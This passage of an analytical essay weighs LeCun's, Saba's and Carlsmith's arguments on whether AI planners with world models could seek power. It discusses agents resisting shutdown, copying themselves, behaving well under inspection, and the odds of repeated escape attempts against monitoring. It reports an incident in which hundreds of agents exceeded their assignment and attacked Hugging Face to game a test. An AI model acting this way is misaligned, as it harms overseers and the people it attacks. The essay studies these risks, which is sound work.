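LeCun has other reasons for optimism that don't depend on world models. In a 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that machines will become intelligent gradually, so engineers will have time to make them safe, and that well-behaved AI systems will police any rogue ones. He also conceded that language models are "not controllable". He expects safety to come from a different design, in which a system pursues an explicit objective within built-in limits, or guardrails. We could write this as

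minimize C(ŝ_T), subject to G(ŝ_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

where ŝ is the state the system predicts, C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G is above zero when a state breaks a rule. LeCun calls such a design "safe by construction", although he told Thompson that how to choose the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

The guardrails apply to predicted states, so they work only as well as the predictions. Suppose a rule bars the corridor piece from square 1. If the system predicts that playing L from square 3 will move the piece to 2, the rule allows the move, but an unforeseen gust may carry the piece to 1.

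So LeCun thinks language models are safe because they can't plan, and future planners will be safe because they will have guardrails. A language model that could plan well would have neither protection. His position therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

### Knowing when a subgoal is met

Saba's *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, published on the Association for Computing Machinery's website after the release of GPT-4, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Saba reasons that a system intent on causing harm would need a plan made up of subgoals. Before moving from the first subgoal to the second, it would have to know that it had achieved the first, which requires knowing what its actions had made true. Saba concludes that language models can't carry out such a plan because they can't tell what is true.

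This argument is about state representations, not transition models. An agent that has to visit square 3 and then square 5 needs to know when it is on square 3, but it doesn't need to predict where a move would take it. Evidence that networks track the state of a game or a story is therefore relevant to Saba's argument, even though it doesn't answer LeCun's.

Saba's evidence is that language models absorb text without being able to decide which parts of it are true. The bigger problem with the argument is that knowing whether a subgoal has been met is usually much easier than that. A thermostat can detect that a room has reached 20 degrees without any general ability to judge truth, and a coding agent can run a test and check whether it passed. Long programming tasks have subgoals too, so if Saba were right, no language-model agent could finish one.

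Saba also broadens his conclusion. He first sets aside damage like a hurricane's and harm from people misusing tools, and reserves "dangerous" for things that decide to cause harm. But he ends by calling language models "harmless" on their own, which would mean they can't cause accidents either. If an agent mistakes an incomplete backup of a company's files for a finished one and deletes the originals, it does harm because it can't tell whether it has met its subgoal.

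### What the case for danger requires

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the opposing case in unusual detail. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties, described below.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
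3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of them will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until people permanently lose power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

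He put the chance of all six at about 5 percent, and raised it to over 10 percent in 2022.

The three properties belong to the first premise. *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This alone requires no particular kind of world model. *Agentic planning* means pursuing objectives by making and carrying out plans "on the basis of models of the world". *Strategic awareness* means that these models represent "with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power".

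The last two properties both require the stronger sense of "world model". Carlsmith says that a strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use the answers in its plans. These are questions about p(s′ | s, a). A network could have a perfect record of the data center it runs in and still be unable to answer them.

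The danger argument also needs the transition model to cover the right subjects. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. The same would be true of Meta's robot arm, whose transition model covers only what happens around a table.

#### Whether the model must be a simulator

Carlsmith describes planning as choosing actions with good outcomes by using a model of how actions lead to outcomes. He says a system only has to do something "close enough" to this for us to predict its behavior in those terms. He places no conditions on its algorithms or on how it represents the world, so it doesn't need an explicit simulator. He also doesn't assume that it represents its goals explicitly or plans all the time.

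He says that MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, qualifies, but that thermostats and forest fires don't. He leaves open whether AlphaStar does, because it plays the video game StarCraft with flexible long-term strategies, but it's unclear whether anything inside it represents their long-term consequences. He also leaves open whether a text predictor like GPT-3 qualifies, since its output may not reveal whether it plans. A model doesn't qualify just by writing a business plan on request, because to qualify it must choose its output in order to promote its objectives.

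The planner can also be a combination of systems, none of which plans by itself. Carlsmith imagines one program that proposes business plans, another that predicts their profits, a third that predicts whether a panel of people would find them ethical, and a fourth that divides the plans into tasks.

If this loose definition counts every competent system as close enough to a planner, the claim that competent systems plan has little content. Carlsmith lists unclear concepts in this area among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He also warns that people have often been wrong to predict that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. This counts against the assumption that powerful AI must plan as people do. It also counts against LeCun's reasoning, since he told Thompson that people think by imagining scenarios and concluded that intelligent machines must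 do something similar.

#### Why the stronger sense matters

Carlsmith argues that a system may seek power as a means, because power is useful for almost any objective. An agent asked to maximize a factory's output, for example, might predict that output would stop if somebody switched the agent off, and so have a reason to prevent that. This argument doesn't assume a desire to dominate, which LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast has to be hardwired. He said that social species such as chimpanzees and wolves have that desire, and that orangutans don't, though they are almost as smart as people.

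To reach that conclusion, the agent has to predict what would happen if it were switched off. Without a transition model that covers this, it would have no reason to resist, unless its training had happened to reward resistance directly. This is the strongest part of LeCun's position, because if language models couldn't predict consequences, the usual explanation of why an AI would seek power wouldn't apply to them.

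### How each side changes the subject

LeCun's claim and Carlsmith's argument are both about predicting the results of actions. Dubois and others answer LeCun with the Othello board or the map in Llama-2, but those are state representations.

LeCun makes the opposite mistake when he infers what language models can do from how engineers build them. His own design has a transition model as a separate component. Language models have no such component, but they may still predict consequences. The Sokoban network also had no built-in model of how moves change the puzzle, but it learned one in its weights during training.

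LeCun gave Thompson the more specific reason that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can't think longer about a harder question. This is true of a single token, but a model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. LeCun replies that real thinking happens in the head, and that people need to write it down only for mathematics and perhaps coding. That may be true of people, but a plan worked out on paper can be just as effective.

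Some arguments for danger contain a similar gap, between being able to plan and having a goal. A model that solves a block-stacking puzzle on request has shown that it can plan, but not that it has an objective of its own. Carlsmith covers this in a separate premise about how hard it will be to control what such systems pursue, and no experiment on world models can establish that premise.

### When prediction is indispensable

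An agent can begin to seek power without predicting anything, but it would probably need prediction to keep succeeding against people who adapt. Suppose an agent has a good policy but no simulator, and its developers trained it in thousands of simulated offices, where agents that held on to their passwords scored higher. It might learn to hold on to passwords without predicting what losing them would mean. It would in effect be seeking power, and it wouldn't need to predict because the trial and error had already happened in training. This habit would work as long as real offices resembled the simulated ones, but it might fail if administrators responded in some new way, much as the Manhattan networks trained on shortest routes failed after a detour. Carlsmith mentions that his argument could be restated in terms of trained behavior carrying over to new situations, though he thinks it is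 stronger when it assumes planning.

An agent that plans in writing needs to make predictions, but it can make them in the text or in a program it runs. LeCun's exception for mathematics and coding matters here because hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of tasks that bring power, is largely a matter of code. The exception may therefore cover one of the abilities LeCun would most need to rule out. He could reasonably reply that taking control would require much more than hacking. Written plans are also easier to catch, because people can read them, provided the model relies on what it writes.

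The next case is an agent that predicts computers and people well but physical objects badly. LeCun's examples of failure are mostly physical. He told his audience at Brown that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In the podcast he said that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for a rocket engine would blow up a dozen before one worked, because much of the necessary knowledge isn't in the instructions. That is a good reason to doubt that a language model could run a factory alone. But an agent could hack, persuade, trade or run a company without touching anything, and could pay people to do the physical work or deceive them into doing it. Its weakness with physical objects would matter most if it tried to do without people. If it relied on them, the crucial predictions would be about how they react, and few published tests of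 action prediction cover this.

#### Trying things out

A coding agent can often rely on trial and error instead of prediction. Could an agent take control in the same way? Suppose each attempt works with probability p, and people notice a failed attempt with probability q and put a stop to the agent. If the attempts are independent, its chance of eventually succeeding is

S = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

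Better prediction raises p, and better monitoring raises q.

| Chance that one attempt works | No failures noticed | 1 in 100 noticed | Half noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 100% | 96% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 95% | 90% |

An agent's inability to predict well protects people only if they also watch for its failures. Even an agent that is right once in a hundred attempts will eventually succeed if nobody notices the failures. But it has almost no chance if people notice half of them, whereas an agent that predicts well still has a chance.

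The chance of being noticed also varies by task. An agent can practice breaking into a copy of a program in private, but it can't practice on a copy of a particular security guard. In reality the attempts wouldn't be independent either, since the agent would learn from its failures and people would learn from the ones they noticed.

An action that can be tried only once is like the last column of the table, where the agent's chance of success is p. To succeed, the agent needs an accurate prediction, unless it is lucky or has a trained habit that happens to fit. The theorems about capable agents also rely on irreversible bets of this kind. Carlsmith says planning is especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar environments with few opportunities for trial and error. An open attempt to stop people from switching AI systems off would probably be such a case, because people would be on guard after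 a failed attempt.

LeCun thinks people will have many chances to get the guardrails right. He told the podcast that it is "ridiculous" to believe we will die if we get them slightly wrong. Engineers took decades to make jet engines reliable, he said, and they will correct AI systems step by step in the same way. But they can correct only the failures they notice. Unlike a jet engine, a system that was good at predicting people might anticipate inspections and behave well until it expected misbehavior to succeed. LeCun's comparison is therefore less convincing for the systems he wants to build, which would predict well, than for systems that predict badly.

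### Accidents and the deliberate pursuit of power

At Brown, LeCun said that choosing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous". *The Agentic Surge* (Toback, 2026) reports that he has also called agents built on language models a "recipe for disaster". These warnings are compatible with his confidence that AI won't take over, because they are about accidents. An agent that can't foresee that a command will erase a customer database may well run it, whereas an agent that copies itself to another computer so that nobody can switch it off is acting deliberately.

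Carlsmith makes the same distinction. A melting nuclear reactor can do terrible damage, but the contamination isn't trying to spread or to avoid being cleaned up, whereas an agent seeking power would try to defeat the people who wanted to stop it. He compares misaligned behavior, meaning unintended behavior that results from a system's objectives, to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He expects people to contain accidents more easily, because the harm an agent does by accident is limited by the power it already has. But that limit rises as people give agents more control. LeCun told anneliesgamble that he would like AI with good predictive models to run chemical plants and jet engines, where accidents could be very serious.

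Better prediction therefore reduces one danger but makes the other possible. An agent that could foresee the loss of the database would be less likely to erase it, but the same ability would help it foresee that people might switch it off. Whether better transition models make AI safer overall depends on the agents' goals.

A recent incident fits neither category neatly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents knowingly went beyond their assignment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, to try to pass a test whose scoring they had misunderstood. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He thinks the agents did "exactly what they've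 been asked to do" and that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by containing them properly. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the investigators, takes nearly the opposite view. She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating by AI agents known six months earlier to a full takeover.

LeCun may be right that better containment would have prevented the attack. But the agents attacked Hugging Face on purpose, to get a high score, and nobody had asked them to. That makes the attack closer to Carlsmith's dishonest employee than to his reactor, though it was still far from an attempt to gain lasting power over people. Cotra is mainly alarmed by the number of agents and by their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and she notes that they made little effort to hide from human investigators.

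The incident is also weak evidence about transition models, because hundreds of agents working for days can achieve a lot by trial and error. It does show that agents that predict badly can still do harm. These agents attacked partly because they were wrong about how the scoring would treat their answers.
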